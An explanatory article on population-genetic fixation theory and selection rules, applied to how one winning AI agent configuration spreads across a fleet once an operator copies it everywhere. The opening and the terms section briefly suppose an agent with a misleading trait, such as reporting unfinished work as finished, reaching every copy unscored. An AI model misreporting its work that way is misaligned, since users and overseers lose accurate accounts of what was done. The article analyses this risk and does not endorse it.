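# Fixation when one AI agent is copied across a fleet, compared with fixation in biological populations

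## How a variant becomes fixed in a biological population

Fixation is the state in which every member of a population carries the same variant of a heritable feature. Population geneticists study how likely a variant is to reach fixation and how many generations it takes. They worked out most of the basic theory between the 1920s and the 1960s, for populations in which a new variant begins with a single carrier and, if it spreads, does so through a long series of births and deaths.

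The operator of a large number of AI agents can fix a variant much faster than a biological population can. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of one agent. It tests a few alternative versions, scores them, and installs the best one everywhere. Every agent then has all of the winner's traits, including any that nobody scored, which could include a habit of misleading users. Only some of biologists' ideas about fixation and chance depend on a variant spreading slowly, so working out which ones apply to the fleet requires looking at how the theory works.

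### Terms

A variant is one form of a heritable feature. In genetics it is usually one version of a gene, and new versions arise by mutation, an error in copying. A variant's frequency is the share of the population that carries it, so a variant carried by 3 of 100 individuals has a frequency of 0.03. A generation is one round of reproduction, in which offspring replace their parents.

Fitness is the average number of offspring that individuals of a given type leave, compared with the rest. If carriers of a variant leave 1.01 offspring for every 1 that non-carriers leave, the variant has a selective advantage of 1%, which geneticists write as s = 0.01. Selection is the change in a variant's frequency caused by differences in fitness. Drift is the change in frequency caused by chance differences in who leaves descendants. A variant with s = 0 is neutral, and only drift changes its frequency.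 The fixation probability is the chance that a variant now present ends up in every individual instead of dying out. The fixation time is the number of generations from a variant's first appearance to its fixation, given that it does fix.

For AI agents, a configuration is everything an operator copies when duplicating an agent: the model's weights, prompt, tools and settings. A fleet is all the running agents that one operator can update. A misleading trait is a heritable disposition that gives users or evaluators false beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, an agent that reports unfinished work as finished has a misleading trait if its copies do the same, even if nothing in the agent resembles a plan to deceive.

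An agent gets its whole configuration from one source, so its closest biological match is an organism like a bacterium, which is haploid (it has one copy of each gene) and asexual (it has one parent). Much of the classical theory concerns diploids, such as people, which have two copies of each gene. The haploid and diploid formulas differ mostly by a factor of two, because N diploid individuals hold 2N copies of a gene. The formulas below are for haploids unless otherwise stated.

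### The Wright–Fisher model

The standard model of drift is named after Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. In a population of N individuals, k carry variant A, so A has frequency p = k/N. Each of the N newborns in the next generation independently draws one parent at random from the whole old generation and copies that parent's type. The newborns then replace the old generation, and the process repeats. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* describes this procedure as N throws of an N-sided die, where each face is a parent and the number of times it comes up is that parent's number of offspring.

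After one generation, the number of carriers follows a binomial distribution. Its average is Np, the same as before, so drift has no preferred direction. The variance of the new frequency is p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as the population grows. With half the population carrying A, one generation typically shifts the frequency by 5 percentage points when N is 100, and by half a point when N is 10,000. Drift ends only when no one carries A or everyone does. Without new mutations, both states are permanent, because newborns can only copy a variant that someone still carries.

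Selection biases the draw of parents. Each carrier of the variant has weight 1 + s and each non-carrier has weight 1, so when a fraction p of the population carries the variant, a newborn's parent is a carrier with probability p(1 + s)/(1 + ps).

Moran's *The survival of a mutant gene under selection* considers a haploid population with overlapping generations. At each step of what is now called the Moran model, one random individual reproduces and one random individual dies. The model behaves like the Wright-Fisher model in most respects, but drift is about twice as fast per generation in the Moran model.

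### Variants that only drift

A neutral variant's probability of fixation equals its current frequency. Eventually, the whole population will descend from just one of the N individuals present today. Each is equally likely to be that ancestor, so if k of them carry the variant, it fixes with probability k/N. A new neutral mutant has one carrier, so it fixes with probability 1/N.

Over the long run, neutral variants become fixed at the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population. A larger population produces more new neutral mutants per generation (N times the mutation rate, where N is the population size), but each has only a 1/N chance of becoming fixed, so the two effects cancel.

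The time to fixation, however, depends strongly on population size. Kimura and Ohta (1969), in *The Average Number of Generations until Fixation of a Mutant Gene*, found that a neutral mutant that fixes in a diploid population takes about 4Nₑ generations on average to do so. Nₑ is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same strength of drift. In a plain Wright–Fisher population, it equals N. For haploids, the average time is about 2N generations.

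According to *The average number and the variance of generations at particular gene frequency*, a neutral mutant on its way to fixation in a diploid population spends an average of two generations at each intermediate frequency. There are 2N − 1 such frequencies, so fixation takes roughly 4N generations on average. A haploid population has N − 1 intermediate frequencies, so fixation takes roughly 2N generations.

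Fixation times vary widely around that mean. Kimura (1970), in *The length of time required for a selectively neutral mutant to reach fixation*, derived the whole distribution and found a standard deviation of 0.538 times the mean, with a long tail of slow cases. In a haploid population of 10,000, a neutral mutant that fixes takes 20,000 generations on average, with a standard deviation of about 10,800. Only 1 in 10,000 such mutants fixes, and the rest die out after about 18 generations on average.

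### Variants with an advantage

In 1927, Haldane calculated how much a small advantage helps a single mutant, in the fifth part of *A Mathematical Theory of Natural and Artificial Selection*. Barrett, M'Gonigle and Otto (2006) restate his equation in *The Distribution of Beneficial Mutant Effects Under Strong Selection*.

Let P be the chance that a mutant's line of descent survives for good. In a large population the mutant's number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1 + s. Each of those offspring founds a line that survives with the same chance P, independently of the others, as long as carriers are rare. The number of offspring with surviving lines is then Poisson with mean (1 + s)P, and the chance that there are none is e^(−(1+s)P). The mutant's own line dies out exactly when none of its offspring's lines survives, so:

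1 − P = e^(−(1+s)P)

For small s, expanding the exponential to its second-order term and solving gives P ≈ 2s. A mutant with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of surviving, and once many individuals carry it, selection brings it to fixation.

Haldane's argument treats the population as endless and the mutant as a single individual. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, removed both restrictions. He treated the frequency x as a quantity that moves continuously and at random, and needed only the mean M and variance V of its change per generation. The fixation probability u(x) then satisfies

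M u′(x) + ½ V u″(x) = 0, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1.

The two end conditions express the fact that an absent variant cannot fix and that a universal one already has. For a haploid population M is sx(1 − x) and V is x(1 − x)/N. The factor x(1 − x) cancels, which leaves u″ = −2Ns u′, an equation whose solution is an exponential. Fitting it to the end conditions gives, for a variant at starting frequency p:

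u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Kimura's own formula is for diploids and has 4Ns where this one has 2Ns. The older results are special cases of this formula. As s goes to zero, u(p) goes to p, the neutral result. For a single mutant, p = 1/N, and when s is small and N is large, u(p) is about 2s.

It also covers harmful variants, which Haldane's argument does not. In a population of 10,000, a variant with s = −0.0001 still fixes about a third as often as a neutral one, but with s = −0.01 the chance falls below one in 10⁸⁸. The product Ns determines whether drift or selection dominates. When its absolute value is much smaller than 1, drift outweighs the difference in fitness, and when it is much larger, selection determines the fate of any variant that survives its first few generations.

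Kimura also let the advantage vary from one generation to the next, as it would if the environment kept changing. When this variation is slight, a single mutant's chance of fixing drops from 2s to about 2s − V, where s is now the average advantage and V its variance between generations. When the variation is large, a variant that is favourable on average can still be lost after it has become fairly common. In Kimura's example, a variant at a frequency of 1% in a very large population, with an average advantage one tenth of the variance, has about a 3% chance of fixing. With that many carriers and a steady advantage, it would have been close to certain to fix.

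### A worked example

In a population of N = 10,000, Kimura's formula gives a single mutant with an advantage of s = 0.01 a fixation probability of 0.0198, or about 2%. A neutral mutant in the same population has a 0.01% chance. The 1% advantage therefore makes fixation nearly 200 times as likely, but the mutant is still lost about 98% of the time.

Nearly all of those failures happen early, mostly by chance. A neutral individual leaves no offspring with probability 36.8%, and the favoured mutant with probability 36.4%. After ten generations, the favoured line has died out with probability 83%, compared with 84% for a neutral one. The 1% advantage is an average over many carriers, so chance outweighs it while there are only two or three. The advantage has more effect as the number of carriers grows. Kimura's formula puts the chance of fixation at 63% from 50 carriers, 86% from 100 and 98%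 from 200. In this population, a variant with this advantage is therefore almost certain to become fixed if it starts at a frequency of 2%, and almost certain to be lost if it starts at 0.01%.

The time for the successful mutants follows from a simple rule. If chance is left out, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s every generation. Barrett and colleagues use this to find how long a variant takes to go from one carrier to all but one:

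T = 2 ln(N − 1) / ln(1 + s), which is close to (2/s) ln N when s is small.

In the example, this comes to about 1,840 generations, less than a tenth of the 20,000 that a neutral mutant takes to fix. The time grows only with the logarithm of N, so making the population a hundred times larger lengthens the favoured variant's rise by only half, while the neutral fixation time increases a hundredfold.

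Plotted against time, the frequency traces an S. It stays close to the floor for hundreds of generations, climbs steeply through the middle, and then flattens out below 100%. Geneticists call the whole course a selective sweep. The same growth rule gives the length of each stretch:

| Part of the rise | Generations |
|---|---|
| One carrier to 1% | 464 |
| 1% to 10% | 241 |
| 10% to 90% | 442 |
| 90% to 99% | 241 |
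| 99% to all but one | 464 |

For 705 generations, or 38% of the time it takes to become fixed, the variant is present in fewer than one individual in ten. Anyone sampling the population during that time would find plenty of non-carriers for comparison. For the first 464 generations, a random sample of 20 individuals would probably include no carriers.

The estimate of 1,840 generations is somewhat too high. Charlesworth (2019), in *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation*, points out that formulas that leave out chance are inaccurate at frequencies close to zero or one, where chance matters most. The mutants that survive are the ones that had good luck at the start, so they spread faster in their first generations than the growth rule predicts. Similarly, the last few non-carriers die out faster than the rule predicts. Including chance, using Kimura and Ohta's diffusion method,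 lowers the estimate to roughly 1,200 generations. The curve keeps its shape, and the large difference in fixation time between favoured and neutral variants remains.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment follows twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each morning, about 5 million cells from each population go into fresh glucose medium, where they multiply to about 500 million by the end of the day. González Casanova, Kurt and colleagues (2015) modeled this routine in *An individual-based model for the Lenski experiment*. They calculated that the effective population size for drift is roughly half the daily sample, with one day as the unit of time. A neutral mutation that fixed by drift alone would therefore take about 5 million days on average, or nearly 14,000 years. The experiment had run for about 9,000 days when they wrote, so any mutation that had fixed by then had almost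 certainly done so with the help of selection, either on the mutation itself or on another mutation in the same genome.

### When favoured variants compete

In a large population, it is often unrealistic to consider one favoured mutant alone, as this section has so far, because other favourable mutations will arise during the 1,840 generations it takes to spread.

Sexual organisms can combine favourable mutations that arise in different individuals. If one parent carries mutation A and the other carries B, some of their offspring may inherit both. In asexual organisms, A and B are in separate lines of descent, and unless B arises again in a carrier of A, one line can become fixed only by eliminating the other. Geneticists call this competition clonal interference.

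Competition between variants that are spreading at the same time delays the fixation of even the one that eventually succeeds. A variant spreads because its carriers are fitter than the population's average, and a competing variant raises that average as it spreads. Suppose A has an advantage of 1% and B, which arises later, has an advantage of 2%. A spreads as usual while B is rare. Once B is common, A's carriers are less fit than average, so A declines and eventually disappears, even if it had escaped early loss and reached a frequency of 30% or 40%.

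Barrett and colleagues estimate how many rival mutations will arise and escape early loss while a variant is spreading. The expected number is P × N × μ × T/2, where μ is the rate of favourable mutations per newborn, P is the chance that a new mutation survives its early generations, and T is the fixation time. The formula divides by 2 because, averaged over the variant's rise, half of the population does not carry it, and rivals arise in that half. In the worked example, with one favourable mutation per 100,000 newborns and advantages all near 1%, the expected number is 1.8, so interference would be routine. With one favourable mutation per 10 million newborns, it is 0.018, and most sweeps would run undisturbed.

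Their computer simulations support this. At low mutation rates, competition hardly altered which mutations fixed. At high rates, only the best of the competing mutations fixed, so those that did had larger advantages on average. When more than about one favourable mutation arose per generation in the whole population, the winning variant usually carried several of them by the time it fixed. The population's total gain in fitness was then greater than the effect of the single mutation under study, often by orders of magnitude. Because selection in an asexual organism acts on the whole genome, the genome's success is poor evidence about the effect of any one part of it.

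Competition of this kind requires favourable mutations to overlap in time. González Casanova and colleagues proved that, in the large-population limit of their model, this competition disappears when such mutations are rare enough. Roughly, the daily chance of a new one must be much smaller than the cube of the advantage it brings. Each mutation then fixes or dies out before the next one appears, and the population moves from one uniform state to another.

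### What the formulas assume

The results above hold under conditions that many natural populations meet fairly well. A fleet that receives copies of one winning agent does not meet three of these conditions.

Kimura's method and Haldane's 2s both depend on families being small. In a Wright–Fisher population of 10,000, the average family has one member, and the largest in any generation usually has six or seven. Kimura treats a variant's frequency as changing by small amounts at a time, and a single huge family would make it jump. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* proves a general form of Haldane's result for a broad class of populations, in which the fixation probability is 2s divided by the variance in family size, where s is the variant's advantage. The variance is about 1 in the Wright–Fisher model, which gives 2s, and close to 2 in the model of Lenski's experiment, which gives about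 s. The more unequal the families, the more often a good variant dies out through bad luck. The paper also describes populations in which one randomly chosen individual occasionally gets a special share of the parenthood, and the theorem's conditions fail if this happens too often.

In practice, each generation has many parents. In the Wright–Fisher model with 10,000 individuals, about 6,300 of them leave at least one offspring. The chance that one particular individual is the parent of the entire next generation is 1 in 10^40,000. A variant carried by one individual could therefore become fixed in a single generation, but this is far too unlikely to expect. An operator produces this result whenever they copy one agent's configuration to the whole fleet.

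Selection, finally, has to be weak. The figure 2s cannot be right for large advantages, since it passes 1 at s = 0.5 and no probability can do that. Barrett and colleagues replace it with 1 − e^(−2s), which stays below 1 and agrees well with their simulations. They had a practical reason to want a better formula, because experiments in unfamiliar environments do produce mutations with very large effects. Worked through for a population of 10,000, their formulas give:

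| Advantage s | 2s | 1 − e^(−2s) | Generations to fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1,851 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 193 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 | 8 |

As selection gets stronger, chance matters less. A mutant that leaves eleven offspring for every one its neighbours leave is nearly certain to become fixed, and rivals have little time to arise. Even so, it needs about eight generations, because it can spread only as fast as its carriers reproduce. Takeover time is the number of rounds a selection rule needs to fill a population with copies of its best member. It has no such minimum when the rule lets one member's copies fill every place in a single round.

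## How truncation selection shortens the spread to one step

In truncation selection, the operator scores every member of a population, keeps the top-scoring fraction T and discards the rest. The operator then copies the survivors until the population is back to its full size N, and the next round begins. Plant and animal breeders do much the same when they breed only from their best stock.

*Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) defines the rule as giving each of the TN best members the same chance, 1/(TN), of supplying any one copy, and members below the cut no chance. If the operator gives every survivor an equal number of copies instead of drawing at random, the ranking alone determines the result. In the extreme case, wholesale copying, only one member survives the cut.

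### Deriving the takeover time

Suppose that one member of the population is better than all the others, that it and its copies always rank first, and that nothing new arises. If the operator keeps a fraction T, each survivor has to fill 1/T places. With T = 1/5, the best member becomes 5, then 25, then 125. After t rounds it has (1/T)^t copies, and these fill the population when (1/T)^t = N. Taking logarithms gives the takeover time:

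t = ln N / ln(1/T)

A population cannot stop partway through a round, so the answer rounds up to a whole number. For N = 10,000:

| Fraction kept (T) | Carriers after each round | Takeover time in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2, 4, 8, … 8,192, 10,000 | 14 |
| 1/5 | 5, 25, 125, 625, 3,125, 10,000 | 6 |
| 1/100 | 100, 10,000 | 2 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Even the mildest rule here takes far fewer rounds than the 1,840 generations that the simple growth rule gives for a variant with a 1% advantage in a biological population of the same size. Part of the difference arises late in the spread, when a favoured gene slows down because the last non-carriers still reproduce almost as well as the carriers. Under truncation selection, non-carriers leave no copies once carriers fill the top fraction. With T = 1/2, the best type reaches 8,192 members in thirteen rounds and takes all the remaining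 places in the next round.

Taken literally, the last row of the table requires the operator to score 10,000 agents. In practice, an operator might test eight candidates on a separate machine and install the best one on a fleet of 10,000. The number of candidates affects how good the winner is likely to be, but not how fast it spreads. The speed depends on how many places in the fleet each survivor fills, and here one survivor fills all 10,000.

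### Other selection rules

The idea of takeover time comes from work on genetic algorithms, programs that search for a good solution by keeping a population of attempts and copying, altering and recombining the better ones. In 1991, Goldberg and Deb compared selection rules by calculation in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, because most claims about the rules rested on a limited number of simulations. They removed everything except selection and worked out each rule's takeover time.

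In tournament selection, the program draws s members at random, copies the best of them, and repeats this until it has filled the next generation. A place goes to an inferior type only if all s contestants are inferior, so if a fraction Q of the population is inferior now, a fraction Q^s will be inferior next round. The takeover time is therefore about (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s. In a population of 10,000, that is 17 rounds for tournaments of two and a little over 4 for tournaments of sixteen. These times are close to those of truncation selection when s equals 1/T, because in both cases the best type at first multiplies by s each round.

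Fitness-proportional selection is far slower. Each member's chance of supplying a copy is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Goldberg and Deb found that takeover then takes on the order of N ln N rounds, or roughly 92,000 for a population of 10,000 whose scores are evenly spread between zero and the maximum. It takes this long because the best member's closest rival scores only about 0.01% less, so it is almost as likely to be copied. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2010) describes how populations under this rule can stagnate as a result. *Genetic Algorithms and the Search for Viable String Vacua* (2014), which used the same rule to search for models in string theory, suggested tournaments as an improvement for larger populations.

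*Evolutionary Computing*, a set of lecture slides adapted from a textbook by Eiben and Smith, gives the takeover time under truncation selection as ln λ / ln(λ/μ) rounds, where λ is the number of offspring and μ is the number kept. The slides credit Goldberg and Deb with the formula, although the four selection rules in their 1991 paper do not include truncation. According to *Let's Get Ready to Rumble*, a 1994 paper by Thomas Bäck estimated the selection intensity of this kind of rule, which the field calls (μ, λ)-selection. Selection intensity, a measure borrowed from population genetics, describes how far one round of selection raises the population's average score. In practice, according to the slides, λ was traditionally about seven times μ, and more recently about three times. In a population of 10,000, those ratios give takeover in 5 and 9 rounds, respectively.

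These figures all assume that the best member survives long enough to multiply. Rudolph, in *Takeover Times and Probabilities of Non-Generational Selection Rules*, points out that takeover time is meaningless if the best member can die out by chance. He analysed one rule that draws two members and writes the better one over a randomly chosen member of the population. The rule can overwrite the best member, and its type disappears in almost half of all runs. The problem is milder in tournaments with randomly drawn contestants. With tournaments of two in a large population, there is about a 14% chance that the program never draws the best member in the first round. Truncation selection avoids the problem when every survivor gets its share of copies.

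### Why the size of the lead stops mattering

Fitness-proportional selection works like natural selection in the Wright–Fisher model. Goldberg and Deb solved the case of two types, one scoring r times as high as the other, and found that the ratio of better to worse members grows by a factor of r each round. A favoured gene follows the same growth rule, with 1 + s in place of r, so a type with only a small advantage again takes many rounds to spread.

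A rule that uses only ranks ignores how far ahead the winner is, so a lead of one point has the same effect as a lead of fifty. Goldberg and Deb saw this as an advantage of ranking, because selection pressure stays steady however the scores cluster.

Suppose that the scores are success rates on a test, that one agent in a population of 10,000 does better than the rest, and that the rest all score the same. Leaving out chance, the time to spread is:

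| Best agent | All others | Fitness-proportional | Truncation, T = 1/5 | Wholesale copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 17 rounds | 6 rounds | 1 round |
| 88% | 80% | 193 rounds | 6 rounds | 1 round |
| 80.1% | 80% | about 14,700 rounds | 6 rounds | 1 round |

In the bottom row's case, the line of the agent with 80.1% would survive only about once in 400 attempts if the program drew parents at random, as in the Wright–Fisher model. Under truncation selection, it takes over every time the test ranks it first.

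*Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population* (Barton and Sachdeva, 2024) studies the closest biological counterpart of a takeover experiment. Its model population has N haploid individuals with different fitnesses and no mutation or recombination, so one of the original types must eventually fix. That type is usually not the fittest, because the lines of the few fittest individuals often die out early. In one simulation with 100,000 individuals, the type that fixed was about 3.3 standard deviations above the average fitness, whereas the fittest of 100,000 random draws from the same normal distribution would typically be about 4.4 above.

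The winning type also rose slowly. It had 569 copies after 1,000 generations and had fixed by generation 17,000. When selection is strong relative to drift, the time a very fit type takes to become established is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of fitness, so halving the fitness differences between individuals roughly doubles that time. An operator who ranked those 100,000 individuals accurately and copied only the top one would fix the fittest type in one round, regardless of the size of the differences.

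### A worked case: population based training

Population based training trains neural networks by combining truncation selection with ordinary learning. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced it in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). The method is old by AI standards, but its copying rule is explicit enough to follow round by round.

The researchers trained a population of networks in parallel to tune their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that control how a network trains. Each network had its own settings. In the reinforcement learning experiments, each agent trained for between 1 million and 10 million steps before it became eligible for replacement. The program then ranked the population by average reward over the last ten episodes. If an agent was in the bottom 20%, the program picked a random member of the top 20% and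 copied its weights and hyperparameters over the weaker agent's. It then changed the copied hyperparameters, for example by multiplying each one by 0.8 or 1.2, and training resumed. The researchers also tried other copying rules, including one that overwrites an agent only if another agent, chosen at random, performs significantly better in a statistical test.

Consider an idealised population of 40, the size they used for a set of 3D tasks called DeepMind Lab. All the agents reach the copying stage together, the copies are exact, and one type always ranks first. In each round, the bottom 8 agents copy from the top 8. At first only one of the top 8 is of the best type, so on average one of the 8 new copies is too, and the type goes from one member to two. The next round takes it to four, and the one after that to eight. Now the whole top fifth belongs to the best type, and every replaced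 agent joins it. The count therefore rises by eight per round:

1 → 2 → 4 → 8 → 16 → 24 → 32 → 40

Takeover needs about seven rounds. The general formula with T = 1/5 and N = 40 gives only three, because it assumes that the operator discards the lower four fifths every round. Population based training replaces only the lowest fifth and leaves the middle three fifths in place. The figure of seven rounds also assumes average luck. In the first round there is a 34% chance that none of the eight agents copies the leader, which delays the takeover but does not endanger it, since the leader stays in the population. The time grows slowly with population size, and a population of 10,000 under the same rule would need about 15 rounds.

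In real runs, agents become eligible at different times, so the population has no shared rounds. A copy also stops being identical to its source almost immediately, because its settings change and it keeps learning. A line of descent can therefore spread through the population, but two of its members may behave differently after a few million steps. A heritable trait can still reach all 40 members of the population this way if further training leaves it intact.

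On DeepMind Lab, the method's best agent averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best agent from a random search using the same number of agents. When training ends, the program returns only the highest-scoring network. Deploying that network widely means copying one winner, no matter how gradually types spread during training.

### How researchers select agent configurations in 2026

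Much current work on self-improving agents keeps the language model's weights fixed and changes the rest of the configuration, which Ren, Rong and colleagues call the scaffold in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026). In the coding agents they study, the scaffold is a repository of source code, so it can be copied exactly.

A change also has to last to spread. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent as self-evolving only if it keeps its updates and uses them in later work, and only if a comparison with the older version shows an improvement. An update could meet this standard inside a single agent, but it would still have to be copied to become fixed in a fleet.

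Ren and colleagues call the pattern behind most of these systems "evaluate-and-select", in which a system uses results on test tasks to choose which agents to develop further. They note that such a system need not pick a single top scorer, and several do not. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of agents that have modified their own code and samples from it to create new ones. The Huxley–Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, so an agent with an ordinary score can still be a favoured parent. Group-Evolving Agents selects a small group of parents and lets them share task records and past modifications.

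A search can keep an archive of agents and still end with a single winner. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *The View from Nowhere*, ran a search of this kind for ten generations with two new agents in each. Every new agent first attempted 10 coding tasks, and those that did well enough attempted 50 more. The search kept an archive of possible parents throughout and used the records of all the evaluated agents, including poor ones, to suggest improvements. After the last generation, the researchers ran the final evaluation on only the highest-scoring agent.

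Their data give some idea of what a population loses at that point. In one run of Group-Evolving Agents, which they used as a baseline, the agents together solved 9 more of the 60 tasks than the best agent did alone, a gap of 15 percentage points. Some of this gap is probably luck, because a task counts as solved if any agent succeeded once, and even identical agents would solve more tasks between them than one agent solves in a single attempt. But some of it may reflect real differences in skill, which a fleet running only the top scorer would lose.

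In each generation, Ren and colleagues' own system, ELITE, writes several modified versions of the current agent, checks that they run, and inspects their code for mechanisms that would work together. It then combines compatible mechanisms into one new agent, rather than copying a top scorer. The new agent replaces its parent if it passes basic checks, and otherwise the parent stays. This produces a single line of descent in which each agent can combine changes from several siblings, somewhat as sexual reproduction combines mutations from different parents.

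| System | What continues during the search | Does one winner supply the final copies? |
|---|---|---|
| Population based training | Top four fifths, plus altered copies from the top fifth | Yes, the program returns the best network |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An archive of possible parents | The search itself does not require it |
| Yan and colleagues' search | An archive, plus records of every evaluated agent | Yes, the top scorer alone goes to final evaluation |
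| ELITE | One agent, rebuilt each generation | One agent remains, but it is not a copy of a winning candidate |

These experiments end with benchmark scores, so they are evidence about how researchers find a good agent and only indirectly about how companies deploy one. After any of these searches, an operator could still put one configuration everywhere, introduce it gradually or keep several in use. But a search that ends with one best agent makes copying it everywhere the easiest choice.

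The scores also show how small a lead can be. On 60 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, ELITE reached 85.6%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 86.7% and the Huxley–Gödel Machine 88.3%, a range of less than two tasks. If an operator treated the resulting agents as three candidates and installed the top scorer, a difference of that size would determine the configuration of every agent in the fleet.

### Rounds, calendar time and tasks

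In Lenski's experiment with bacteria, the population grows by about the same amount each day, so measuring evolution in days or generations makes little difference. For AI agents, selection rounds, calendar time and the number of tasks done can vary independently, so it matters which of them "fast" refers to.

Takeover time is measured in selection rounds, but rounds differ in how many members they replace. Rudolph analyzes rules that replace at most one member per round. When such a rule compares two random members and overwrites the worse one with the better, takeover in a population of 10,000 needs about 98,000 rounds on average, or fewer than ten per member. Fitness-proportional selection needs a similar number, 92,000, but each of those rounds replaces the entire population.

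Calendar time depends mostly on how long scoring takes. Testing M candidates on K tasks requires M × K attempts, and an attempt at a hard programming task can be slow. ELITE skips these tests during its search, and Ren and colleagues report that, in the settings they compared, its search took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine's and a third as long as the Huxley–Gödel Machine's. Copying the finished configuration takes additional time, which depends on how quickly the operator can update running agents.

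The number of tasks done matters most to the people who rely on the agents. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 agents, each agent does 100 tasks a week, and the operator holds one selection round at the end of each week. One agent starts with a new trait, and agents with the trait always rank first. With T = 1/2, the trait becomes universal after 14 weeks, and its carriers do about 1.6 million tasks in that time, or 12% of the fleet's work. With wholesale copying, the trait becomes universal after one week, and its carriers do about 13 million tasks over the same 14 weeks, or 93% of the work. Takeover is 14 times as fast, while the carriers do about eight times as many tasks. If the fleet were ten times as busy, both task counts would be ten times as large, but neither takeover time would change.

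### One step to copy, many to search

Takeover time is measured from a point when the best member already exists. Goldberg and Deb warned that their results were not the time a genetic algorithm needs to solve a problem, because they had only calculated how fast selection picks the best from a fixed set. A real search must first find a good solution, and fast takeover can hinder this, because if one early success fills the population, little variety is left from which to build something better. Goldberg and Deb suspected that this was why Genitor, the rule with the strongest early growth in their comparison, needed large or multiple populations to work well. Rudolph preferred rules that never lose the best member but let it spread slowly. Jaderberg and colleagues found that population based training gave poorer and more variable results with ten or fewer networks, which they attributed to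 a lack of diversity.

An operator whose fleet is separate from the search does not face this trade-off. The candidates can stay varied for as long as the search runs, and the whole fleet can still receive the winner at once.

The search still counts towards a trait's fixation time, which geneticists measure from the trait's first appearance. Suppose a trait first appears in the third generation of a ten-generation search and the eventual winner inherits it. The trait goes through seven more generations of candidates before the operator copies the winner to the fleet, so it takes eight rounds to become universal. In the fleet, it goes from absent to universal in the last of those rounds.

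## What becomes of drift when one winner supplies every copy

In a Wright–Fisher population of 10,000, one individual almost never becomes the parent of the entire next generation, so the classical formulas can ignore the possibility. Population geneticists have built other models in which very large families are common, partly because some fish, plants and viruses seem to have them. Copying one agent across an entire fleet is the most extreme case of these models. Some results about drift hold in them for families of any size, while others depend on families being small.

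### Effective population size

In the 1970s Chris Cannings proposed a class of models that leaves the distribution of family sizes open. Each of N individuals has a random number of offspring, and the numbers always add up to N. The only other condition is exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels of any two individuals leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Everyone therefore starts with the same prospects, but family sizes can turn out very unequal. The class includes the Wright–Fisher model. It also includes wholesale copying of a randomly chosen winner, where one individual has all N offspring and the others have none.

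Operators pick winners by score, but if a trait has no connection with the score, agents that carry it are as likely to win as those that don't, so the choice is effectively random with respect to that trait.

The strength of drift in a Cannings model depends on how often two members of the new generation have the same parent. Let c be the chance that a random pair does. The effective population size Nₑ is 1/c, which equals N in the Wright–Fisher model, where any two newborns share a parent with probability 1/N. For other family sizes, note that a parent with ν offspring accounts for ν(ν − 1) of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Adding this up over all the parents, whose average family size is 1, gives

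c = σ²/(N − 1), so Nₑ = (N − 1)/σ²

where σ² is the variance in family size. Under truncation selection with equal shares, the fraction T that survives the cut leaves 1/T copies each and the rest leave none, so σ² is 1/T − 1. For a fleet of 10,000 agents and a trait that has no effect on the score:

| Fraction kept (T) | Copies per survivor | Chance that two agents share a source | Effective size |
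|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.01% | 9,999 |
| 1/5 | 5 | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 0.99% | 101 |
| 1/10,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 1 |

Keeping the better half of the fleet causes about as much drift per round as Wright–Fisher reproduction. When one winner supplies every copy, every pair of agents has the same source, so the effective population size is 1 whether the fleet has ten agents or ten million.

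The Wright–Fisher formula for the variance of a neutral trait's frequency holds in every Cannings model when Nₑ replaces N. If half of the population carries the trait, wholesale copying moves the frequency by 50 percentage points, because the result is always 0% or 100%. Wright–Fisher reproduction in a population of 10,000 typically moves it by half a percentage point.

Diversity, measured as the chance that two random members differ in a neutral trait, falls on average by a fraction 1/Nₑ each round. The Wright–Fisher population takes about 6,900 generations to lose half its diversity, while a fleet under wholesale copying loses all of it in one round.

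These effective sizes are measured in rounds of copying, not days. If an operator copies one winner to the whole fleet about once a year, two agents have on average a 1 in 52 chance per week of acquiring a common source, so the effective size measured in weeks is 52.

### A neutral trait's chances

In every Cannings model, a neutral trait at frequency p fixes with probability p, however unequal the family sizes are. Der (2010), in *A Theory of Generalised Population Processes*, derives this from the fact that carriers and non-carriers have the same average family size, which keeps the expected number of carriers constant until the trait dies out or reaches everyone.

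For a fleet, p is the trait's frequency among the candidates, not among the running agents. Suppose an operator tests eight candidates, two of which end every answer with a needless summary, and this habit is unrelated to the test score. The habit then has a 25% chance of reaching the whole fleet. If none of the eight candidates has the habit, it will disappear even if all 10,000 running agents have it.

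Copying one winner across the whole fleet shortens drift to a single round, in which a habit either fixes or disappears. In a Wright–Fisher population of 10,000, by contrast, a neutral variant that starts at 25% and eventually fixes takes about 17,300 generations on average, according to a formula of Kimura's that Der restates.

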